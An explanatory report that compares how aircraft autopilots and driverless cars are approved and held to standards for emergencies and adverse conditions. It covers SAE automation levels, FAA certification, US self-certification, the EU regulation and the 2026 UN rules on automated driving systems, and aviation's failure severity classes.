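# Why driverless cars and aircraft autopilots face different standards for emergencies and bad conditions

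## What do autopilots and driverless cars do, and what is left to people?

An autopilot is aircraft equipment that holds or follows a flight path chosen by the pilots. A driverless car needs no human driver because its automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, does all the driving within stated conditions. Both can control a moving vehicle for long stretches while nobody touches the controls, and people often compare them. When something goes wrong in an airliner, the autopilot may disconnect and leave the problem to two trained pilots. In a driverless car, the ADS has to handle the problem itself because there is no driver to take over. Yet the airliner has to meet far stricter reliability rules than the car.

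Much of the difference between the standards comes from what each rule applies to. The strictest rules for airliners apply to the whole aircraft with its crew. The aircraft cannot stop in the air and may have hundreds of people on board. The autopilot is one piece of its equipment, and the crew can fly without it for most of a flight.

### An ordinary flight

Before departure, the pilots load the route into the flight management system, a computer that tracks the aircraft's position and calculates altitudes and speeds for each part of the trip. Once switched on, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow that route or to hold a heading or altitude a pilot has set. The autothrottle adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed or thrust. Pilots select these functions as "modes". *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration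 (FAA), covers modes for heading, altitude, route-following, approach and thrust, among others.

Pilots normally take off by hand and switch the autopilot on during the climb. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots*, a US rule for airliners, limits how low they may use it, based partly on what the system is certified to do. Pilots also fly most landings by hand, although suitably equipped aircraft can land automatically in fog.

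In between, the crew do many things that the autopilot does not. A controller who wants the aircraft to turn usually tells the pilots by radio. One of them reads the instruction back and turns a knob, and the autopilot then banks the aircraft. The crew also run the checklists, set the flaps and landing gear, ask for a route around storms, and decide whether to continue or divert.

Before a cross-country flight, US rules require the person responsible to know the forecast weather, the fuel needed, the alternatives if the flight cannot reach its destination, any known delays and the runway lengths. Goodrich, Nickolaou and Moore, engineers at NASA and General Motors, list these duties in *Transformational Autonomy and Personal Transportation*, a comparison of cars and small aircraft. They add that pilots would think it reckless to rely on automatic route planning alone.

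Pilots remain responsible for the flight path even when neither has a hand on the controls. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding advice to airlines, one pilot at a time is the "pilot flying" and counts as controlling the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off. The other pilot monitors and should always be ready to step in. Both should know where the aircraft is going and be able to fly it there manually. The FAA also warns airlines against policies that cover only the use of automation, since these can shift responsibility from the pilots to the equipment.

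Pilots can only supervise a system if they know what it is doing. The US certification rule for flight guidance, published in the eCFR (the government's online Code of Federal Regulations), therefore requires a display of the current mode and of any change the system makes to it. The position of a switch does not count as a display, because the system may have changed from the mode the pilot selected.

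eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. If an in-flight emergency needs immediate action, the captain may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules in that part of the code, as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who deviates from a controller's clearance must tell air traffic control as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), but has to send the regulator a written report only if it asks for one. An autopilot has no comparable authority. It keeps flying the selected path until it disconnects or a pilot changes the selection.

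### Who drives the car

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It starts with the driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for hazards and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The driving task excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel. This exclusion matters little on the road, where a phone can plan a route well enough, but a similar definition for aviation would leave out a large part of the crew's job.

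SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who does the driving and who takes over when the automation cannot continue. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for the comparison with aircraft.

- **Level 2, driver assistance.** The system steers and controls speed, and a human driver watches the road throughout. (SAE International's own name for this is "partial driving automation"; it keeps "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system does only one of the two.) A UN regulation on such systems, published by the EU on EUR-Lex, also makes the driver responsible for supervising the system and its surroundings.
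- **Level 3, with a driver on call.** The ADS does the whole driving task. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but must be able to respond when the ADS asks for help or when something in the vehicle has plainly broken.
- **Level 4, with no driver needed.** The ADS does the whole driving task and also copes when it cannot continue. Anyone on board is a passenger, including a person who happens to be sitting behind the wheel.

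Each level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car may have features at different levels. A car could offer Level 3 in motorway traffic jams and need an ordinary driver for the rest of the trip. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, whatever the human does, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. SAE International describes its levels as a classification. They are not safety requirements, and a Level 4 label is no evidence that a car drives well.

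Levels 3 and 4 both limit where and when the ADS may drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A much more capable robotaxi also has an ODD, but a larger one.

Fallback is the response, by a person or the system, when the automation can no longer do its task. At Level 3, the person must respond. The automated driving system (ADS) may be able to stop safely by itself in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but it does not qualify as Level 4 unless it can do so everywhere in its operational design domain (ODD).

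A Level 4 fallback usually ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026. Those rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. In proposed guidance on the rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle ends up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. These places differ greatly in safety, and under the guidance the choice depends on the situation and on what the system can still do.

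An aircraft in flight has no such option. After a failure, its crew must aim for continued safe flight and landing, which means keeping the aircraft under control until it is safely on the ground.

### Emergencies and adverse conditions

An emergency is a failure or a sudden threat, such as an engine stopping, a tyre bursting or a computer failing. In adverse conditions, everything may be working, but the weather, visibility or surface is near the limits of what the car or aircraft was designed to handle. Dense fog, for example, is an adverse condition for both a car and an airliner on approach.

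Engineers in both fields distinguish roughly between emergencies and bad conditions. The FAA's guidance on autopilots separates performance in "rare normal" conditions from performance in "non-normal" ones, and covers icing under normal and rare normal conditions. SAE International gives two triggers for fallback: a failure that stops the system driving reliably, and leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed to drive in.

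Emergencies and bad conditions don't correspond exactly to SAE International's categories. A child running into the road is an emergency in everyday speech and in this report, but SAE International counts the response as part of normal driving, so an ADS is supposed to brake for the child without any fallback. Bad conditions can also cause an emergency, as when snow covers a sensor. And a brief departure from ideal conditions need not end the trip. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines crosses a short stretch of faded paint by using its map and the car in front. When the lines later vanish for longer, it asks the person to take over.

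### One lost sensor in four vehicles

An airliner carries several probes that measure airspeed, and if one fails, the autopilot will often keep working. If the remaining readings stop agreeing, the autopilot may disconnect. The certification rule in eCFR then requires a prompt visual and audible warning to each pilot. The pilot flying takes the controls while the other works through the checklist and talks to the controllers. The captain decides where to land, and if the aircraft is over an ocean, the landing may be hours away.

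SAE International gives the example of a driver-assistance feature that steers the car until a camera fails and it can no longer detect the lane markings reliably. The feature shows a fault message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has to steer immediately. This feature is Level 1, but the driver has the same duty at Level 2.

When a Level 3 car loses a radar, the ADS may not shut off so abruptly. It prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, so that he or she can do so in an orderly way. A few seconds might not be enough for someone who was reading.

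When part of a driverless car fails, the car has to cope using the parts that still work. In SAE International's Level 4 example, a computing module fails and the automated driving system (ADS) switches to a spare one to bring the vehicle to a stop. The ADS has the same duty if it loses a sensor. The remaining sensors may not be enough for normal driving, but they must be enough for the manoeuvre that ends the trip. In another of the examples, a car in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A person in a remote centre may advise such a car, for example by suggesting a path around roadworks, but SAE International defines this as assistance, and the ADS still does the driving.

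An airliner's autopilot, like a car's driver-assistance system but unlike a driverless car, is allowed to disengage and leave a human to take over at once. A driver who takes over can usually stop the car, whereas pilots still have to land the aircraft.

### The automation and the whole vehicle

A standard for the automation sets what the equipment must do by itself and how it is allowed to fail. A standard for the whole vehicle covers everything safety depends on, including the structure, the engines or brakes, the automation, and the crew or driver if there is one.

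An autopilot can disconnect in cruise and still meet the automation standard, provided that the aircraft stays controllable and the pilots know about the disconnection. During an automatic landing in fog, the pilots have less time to respond, and the equipment has to meet stricter requirements. The standard for the whole airliner is much harder to meet, because it covers what happens after the disconnection and after many other failures unrelated to the autopilot.

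In a driverless car, the two standards are nearly the same, because the ADS or the rest of the vehicle has to provide whatever safety a driver would have. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises a draft that a UN working party adopted in January 2026. The draft requires an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is far more than an autopilot has to do, since an autopilot doesn't need to see pedestrians or read road signs. But the benchmark is still human driving, and even competent, careful drivers sometimes crash.

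The saying "planes have flown themselves for decades" is misleading because it mixes up the two standards. Autocar's *Autopilot*, a magazine article from about 2018, reports that car company executives had used the argument more than once. Tony Henley, an avionics specialist who had spent 35 years at BAE Systems, replied in the article that airliners are highly automated but not autonomous, and that the law required a human to be in control.

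*Why Direct to Autonomy*, a post from Airbus's innovation unit Acubed, illustrates the same distinction with the example of an obstacle. A car on cruise control or an aircraft on autopilot keeps going even if there is an object in its path, while an autonomous vehicle would detect the object and go around it. Acubed had a commercial reason to stress the difference, because it was developing a self-piloted air taxi, but Goodrich and colleagues describe autopilots in much the same way. They liken an autopilot following a programmed route to Level 2 driving automation, because it takes over the physical work for long periods but detects too little of its surroundings for the operator to stop watching.

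The decades of experience with autopilots are experience of automation under human supervision. People who cite the airlines' safety record in support of driverless cars are crediting the autopilot with the joint work of aircraft, pilots and controllers. The comparison also leaves out how much harder the fallback is in the air. Goodrich and colleagues estimate that a car can typically go from cruising to a reasonably safe stop at the roadside in well under a minute. A fully autonomous airliner would have to do everything the crew now do after the autopilot disconnects, and keep doing it until it reached a runway.

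## Who approves the automation, and on what evidence?

An airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a government authority has examined its design, including the autopilot. In Europe, authorities must likewise approve a driverless car's automated driving system (ADS) before the manufacturer can sell the car. In the United States, the manufacturer itself declares that the car meets the federal safety standards, which contain very little about driving.

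### From a design to a type certificate

Type certification is an authority's approval of an aircraft design. A supplier can get separate FAA approval for an autopilot as a piece of equipment, but this does not allow anyone to install it in an airliner. The aircraft manufacturer has to show that the autopilot is safe in that aircraft, with its own sensors, controls and crew.

The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. Most of these are the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft, normally in the version in force on the date of application. When a design has a feature the standards did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule discussed below, describes years of using such conditions for new flight control technology.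 A manufacturer that also wants approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must meet both sets of standards where they differ, or negotiate an exception.

Engineers then carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list each system's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly or operated at the wrong moment. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer. If the autopilot disconnects in cruise with a clear warning, the crew fly by hand and the effect is usually small. If it steers the aircraft wrongly just above the runway in fog, many people may die, so the engineers class that failure condition as catastrophic.

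A system safety assessment then traces how failures of individual parts could combine to produce each of those effects. It also identifies single events, such as a fire or a lightning strike, that could disable several supposedly independent units at once. SAE International publishes the usual guides to this work. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods, and ARP4754 covers the wider process of turning what the aircraft must do into requirements for each system.

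Software needs a different kind of evidence, because nobody can measure in advance how often a design mistake will show up. The standard DO-178C requires a disciplined development process, which is stricter for software that could do more harm. Level A software, which could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a programmed decision can change the outcome by itself. A companion standard, DO-254, covers complex electronic hardware.

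The FAA tightened its rules for safety assessments in August 2024. The older criteria, from 1970, allowed it to certify an aircraft with a dangerous latent failure, one that nobody detects when it happens. For example, a backup valve might stick and go unnoticed for months until the main valve failed too. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from any two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also include the inspections needed to find hidden failures in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance limits. Such inspections had previously been only industry practice.

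This reform took more than two decades. Several FAA advisory groups had studied the problem since the 1990s but recommended inconsistent criteria. In 2006 the FAA assigned the work to a single group, which finished in 2010. EASA adopted that group's recommendations in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did. The new rule applies to manufacturers seeking new type certificates, so it does little for aircraft already in service.

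Flight tests check the analysis. For the autopilot, test pilots introduce faults and wait a set time before correcting them, because a crew may be slow to notice them. US rules also require at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aircraft and its equipment work reliably, or 300 hours if it has a turbine engine of a type new to certified aircraft. A few hundred hours can't show whether a failure happens only once in many millions of hours, which is why so much of the evidence comes from analysis. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate.

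### What delegation means

FAA staff do not check all of this evidence themselves. Federal law lets the agency authorise qualified people outside government to review test results and analyses and decide, on its behalf, whether the design complies with particular rules. A large manufacturer can hold an authorisation for a unit of its own employees to do this work.

The FAA would need far more engineers to make every routine finding itself, and the manufacturer's specialists often know the technology better. But the manufacturer pays these specialists to judge its own work, and if it misjudges how pilots will react to a failure, they may share the mistake. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors.

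Delegation is still different from self-certification. The FAA sets the certification basis, decides which findings to make itself, issues the type certificate and can withdraw the authorisation.

### The airline, the pilots and later defects

The type certificate covers only the design. An airline needs its own certificate and a set of operations specifications, in which the FAA lists what that airline may do. Even if an aircraft can land itself in dense fog, the airline can't use that capability with passengers until the FAA has reviewed the equipment, maintenance and crew training and authorised its use. Pilots need a qualification for the aircraft type and return regularly to a simulator, where examiners test how they handle failures.

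Airline pilots are trained to use the autopilot, and the FAA can rely on that training when it decides which kinds of autopilot failure are acceptable. Driver assistance in cars has no close equivalent to this training. A driver can buy a car with a Level 2 system and use it the same day without any instruction.

If a defect appears in service and other aircraft of the same design are likely to have it, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive. The directive may order an inspection, a repair, a new procedure or, in the worst cases, an immediate halt to flying. Anyone who operates the aircraft without complying breaks the law on every flight.

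### The United States lets carmakers certify themselves

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Under self-certification, the carmaker declares that a vehicle meets them, without prior government approval. NHTSA can test cars after they go on sale and act against any that fail.

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of them apply to new vehicle designs, especially those with automated driving systems. Many assume a human driver, and none tests whether a car will yield to a pedestrian or get past a fire engine. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard before any federal official has judged how it drives.

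A car without a driver's controls gets more federal attention because it may break rules written around those controls, in which case it needs an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, subject to extra oversight, according to the agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The same package included a three-year, $5 million research partnership to speed up NHTSA's existing work on a national performance standard, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight.

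Tesla's Cybercab has challenged this arrangement. Bode (2026), in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, a strongly critical blog post, reported that NHTSA was investigating the car's deployment in Austin. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted in the post, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was frustrated with Tesla, because it had shown in the Zoox case that it expected developers to seek exemptions. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. Developers would then have one less reason to request an exemption, and such requests are one of the few occasions when the federal government examines a driverless car before it enters service.

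Most federal oversight of driverless cars comes after they are on the road. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS). It can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, although manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. A software recall may be an over-the-air update. Unlike an airworthiness directive, a recall mainly binds the manufacturer, which must offer a free remedy. A private owner can generally keep driving without getting it. This difference matters less for a robotaxi company that can update every car in its own fleet.

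Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The evidence that led to the recall came from driving on public roads. Aviation rules also draw on evidence from aircraft in service, as the 2024 rule shows, but an airliner's manufacturer must submit its hazard analysis to the authority before the aircraft enters service.

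In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless car developers about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Fischer notes that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. NHTSA asked developers to bring solutions to meetings and warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers. Because no rule covers driving behaviour, NHTSA has to argue after an incident that the vehicle's behaviour was a safety defect.

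### Federal and state rules in late 2026

NHTSA intends to write its first performance standard for driverless cars. In the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, it acknowledges that there is still no uniform way to assess how safely an ADS performs. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", things an ADS must be able to do on the road, and to test each of them. The agenda scheduled an advance notice, which is an early request for comment, for October 2026. The agency would normally still have to publish a proposal before issuing a final rule. In September, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) described the notice as still in development.

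Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal that officials aimed to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The research partnership meant to inform the standard is due to run for three years from July 2026, so it would end after that date.

US law also requires such a standard to be objective, so that, as Morrison put it, a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. A braking test meets this requirement easily because it checks whether the car stops within a given distance. City driving is much harder to reduce to repeatable tests, and a manufacturer could tune a system to pass them without making it equally good at everything else. A more open-ended assessment would catch more of these problems, but it would depend on an official's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with self-certification.

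States control licensing, registration and traffic law, so they decide whether a driverless car may operate on their roads. The non-binding national strategy that the US Department of Transportation published in September 2026 does not change this division of authority, according to Fischer. The department has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would amend NHTSA's powers over vehicles with an ADS.

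California comes closer than the federal government to approving a driverless car in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. An applicant for deployment has to describe the ODD, certify that the car can obey traffic law within it, report on its testing and show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Much of what the two agencies receive is the company's own account of its system, and they do not examine the software line by line.

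But California can act quickly. It suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Europe approves first

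Type approval is the road vehicle equivalent of type certification. An authority, often relying on a specialised testing organisation, checks the design before the manufacturer can sell vehicles built to it. EU Regulation 2022/1426 extended this system to the ADS of fully automated vehicles. As first adopted, the regulation covered vehicles made in small series, with a limit of 1,500 passenger cars of each type per year.

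The EU regulation sets performance requirements and tests, but its drafters did not think these would be enough for something as complex as an automated driving system. It therefore also requires documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to vehicle occupants or other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, which is a set of responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks.

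A robotaxi company whose vehicle has EU approval may still need national or local permission to start a service, because member states control how such vehicles operate in traffic. Aviation likewise separates approval of an airliner from permission for an airline to operate.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two versions of its ADS rules, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation. Both rely on similar evidence to the EU regulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft rules, describes their central element as the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

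A manufacturer that claims its car can safely cross a junction at night, for example, must identify the hazards, explain how the design deals with them and support the claim with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also show that the simulation is realistic enough to rely on. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-related events and use what it learns to revise the safety case. The cars must record the data needed for this.

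The rules contain few numerical limits on driving. The draft requires, for example, that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the forum, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting record in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

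The benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" leaves much open to argument. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, shows how regulators can turn the phrase into numbers. When a car cuts in ahead, the regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If that driver would have avoided the crash, the automation should avoid it too. The calculation works for one well-defined manoeuvre on a motorway. It would be much harder to specify what a careful driver does when a police officer, a cyclist and a broken traffic light all need attention at once.

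The guidance meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently is also unfinished. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework and did not regard them as definitive validation of the technology.

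### Who is bound by the UN rules, and when

The two versions have much the same technical content, but they belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the 1958 agreement has 62 parties, including the European Union, Japan and Britain. Under it, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

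The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote. Under the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. A country can also accept the regulation but notify the UN that it will not apply it from that date.

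The version under the 1998 agreement does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Vorano reported in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Canada will have to write domestic rules. China told the forum that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The US voted for the text, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy it into US law. An American robotaxi company could therefore need a full safety case to sell its car in Europe but not to meet US federal standards.

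### Three engineering standards and a missed pedestrian

Engineers use several voluntary standards to assemble the evidence for an automated driving system. If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has broken, the problem falls under ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. This standard rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it. In an ordinary car, the driver's ability to brake or steer away may lower the rating. Passengers in a driverless car can't do either, so the car's design has to do more to control the hazard.

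ISO 21448 covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a fault, such as when every part is working but the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. This includes behaviour caused by sensor limits, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and try to shrink the set of dangerous situations they have not yet discovered. In its letter about emergency scenes, NHTSA used a term from this standard, "functional insufficiency", to describe the cars' behaviour.

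UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole product. It lists topics that the safety case has to address, including maintenance and the people who support the vehicle, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving ability. A company can follow UL 4600 closely and still release a vehicle that drives poorly if the company's evidence is wrong, though an independent assessor has a better chance of noticing the error.

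### Why learned software is hard to certify

Aviation's method works best when engineers can write down exactly what the software should do. For example, an autopilot might have to disconnect when its airspeed readings differ by more than a set amount. An engineer can trace that requirement to a few lines of code and test values on either side of the limit.

Driverless cars recognise much of their surroundings with neural networks, software that engineers train on many examples. Nobody can write an equally exact requirement for recognising a pedestrian in every posture, outfit and light. Even the definition of a road user is open to dispute. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a proposal to include animals, which led some experts to ask whether an automated driving system would have to respond to insects.

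Tracing the code is also less useful for a neural network. A network typically runs the same arithmetic on every image, so a few images can exercise nearly all of its code while revealing almost nothing about what it will recognise. What it has learned is spread across millions of numerical settings, and no single setting corresponds to a requirement. Retraining it to fix one mistake can change its response to scenes it used to handle correctly. Engineers can test it on a large, well-chosen set of images, but the result is a statistical estimate that holds only to the extent that those images resemble real road scenes.

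EASA is trying to adapt certification to this kind of software. Its concept paper of March 2024 proposed "learning assurance", which requires the developer to justify the training data as well as the finished model. The training data must represent the conditions in which the system will work, and the developer must measure the model's performance on separate data not used in training. Training ends before approval, so the system does not keep learning in service. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later.

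In November 2025 EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment. A planned second proposal was to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. Neither the concept paper nor the first proposal provides a way to certify a neural network that flies an airliner without human supervision. Road regulators already have to judge driverless cars that depend on learned perception. The safety case lets them do so without an exact requirement for everything the car must recognise.

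### The regimes side by side

The table compares the main routes to approval as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Airliner system in the US | ADS in the US | ADS under EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ADS under the 1958 UN agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The FAA, with authorised company staff making many findings | The manufacturer on federal standards; states on road use | A national type-approval authority; member states on operation | The approval authority of a participating country |
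| **When** | Before passenger service, with further approval for the airline | No federal approval of the driving before use; some states require permits | Before sale | Before sale, once the regulation takes effect (late January 2027 at the earliest) |
| **On what evidence** | Hazard and safety assessments, software and hardware assurance, flight tests | Compliance with equipment standards; state permit applications | Tests, safety documentation, safety management system | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests |
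| **After a defect** | The FAA issues an airworthiness directive that binds operators | The manufacturer recalls the vehicles, by choice or by order; a state may restrict or suspend a permit | The authority can require corrections or a recall, or withdraw approval | The manufacturer reports and corrects the problem; the authority can withdraw approval |

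## What does a failure cost, and how rare must it be?

Safety engineers in both industries allow a failure to happen more often if it does less harm. In aviation, each kind of system failure has a numerical limit based on this principle, and the strictest is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Carmakers have numerical targets for their electronic hardware, but regulators mostly judge how a driverless car drives by comparing it with a human driver.

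### Deaths, bystanders and breakdowns

An airliner crash can kill nearly everyone on board. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. A fatal road crash in the United States kills about 1.1 people on average.

An aircraft in the air also has few ways to have a small accident. Jack Langelaan, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, told the journalist Adam Hadhazy for an *Aerospace America* article that aircraft do not have fender-benders. If two collide in the sky, they will come down, possibly on bystanders.

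Such deaths on the ground are rare, but bystanders make up a large share of road deaths. Pedestrians and cyclists account for about a fifth of the US total, and many other victims are in a car that someone else's car hits. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, bystanders have not chosen to use it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessments for airliners, asks manufacturers to consider people outside the aircraft, but its examples are mostly ground workers, such as a mechanic who gets an electric shock. People under the flight path hardly need a separate limit, because a crash that could kill them would usually kill people on board as well.

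Most car breakdowns hurt nobody, since the driver can usually coast to the shoulder and call a tow truck. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) cites official figures in which vehicle faults account for less than 1% of accidents in Great Britain and about 2% in the United States. These figures do not measure how often a fault leads to an accident, but breakdowns are common and crashes caused by faults are few, so only a small proportion of faults must end in a crash.

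Most equipment failures in airliners also end harmlessly, but for a different reason. The aircraft has a second engine, hydraulic system or computer, and the flight continues on that. Without these backups, many of the same failures would be fatal.

### Shared software and the price of a spare

Backup parts protect well against random faults. Suppose a company runs 10,000 robotaxis for ten hours a day, and a certain hardware fault occurs once in 100 million hours. One car in the fleet would have that fault about every three years. But a software mistake is in every car, so if a particular layout of traffic cones triggers it, it could affect dozens of cars in one morning. A backup computer running the same program would have the same mistake.

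The Boeing 737 MAX had a design fault of this kind. In October 2018 and March 2019, its flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Authorities then grounded the whole fleet, for 20 months in the United States. Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones also involved thousands of cars with the same software. But shared software makes repairs quicker, since one update can correct every car.

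The cost of spare equipment is easier to bear when many passengers share it. Some round numbers illustrate the difference:

- An airliner that makes four flights a day with 150 passengers, for 25 years, carries about 5.5 million passengers.
- A robotaxi that makes 20 trips a day with an average of 1.5 passengers, for five years, carries about 55,000.
- A private driverless car that makes three trips a day with the same average load, for 15 years, carries about 25,000.

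If backup brakes, steering and computing add $10,000 to the price of the robotaxi, they cost about 18 cents per passenger. The airliner could carry $1 million of backup equipment for the same cost per passenger. In the private car, the $10,000 comes to about 40 cents per passenger, but the buyer has to pay it all upfront. These figures leave out maintenance and the effects of added weight, which makes an airliner burn more fuel on every flight.

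### Aviation's severity classes

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes. Each step up in severity, from minor to catastrophic, makes the limit 100 times stricter.

| Class | Effect on aircraft and crew | Effect on passengers and others | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No safety effect** | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| **Minor** | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
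| **Major** | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| **Hazardous** | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| **Catastrophic** | Usually loss of the aircraft; death or incapacity of pilots | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion or less |

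A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic. There is no higher class for failures that would kill more people, so one that would kill two faces the same limit on probability as one that would kill 400.

The probability is an average. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet by the hours the fleet will fly. Averaging could hide a danger that lasts only a few minutes, such as a fault that matters only during landing. For these cases the FAA wants the probability per flight, treated as if every flight lasted one hour, so a landing fault doesn't look ten times rarer on a ten-hour flight. A manufacturer that designs an aircraft to land in dense fog should also normally assume in its analysis that the fog is there, and not lower the probability because fog is uncommon.

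Autopilot failures can fall into any of the classes, depending partly on what the crew can do about them. A manufacturer may assume that the pilots will correct a problem if they will notice it and can correct it without exceptional skill or too much extra work. The FAA expects specialists to check this, sometimes in a simulator. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error, so once the specialists are satisfied, the analysis can treat the correct response as certain.

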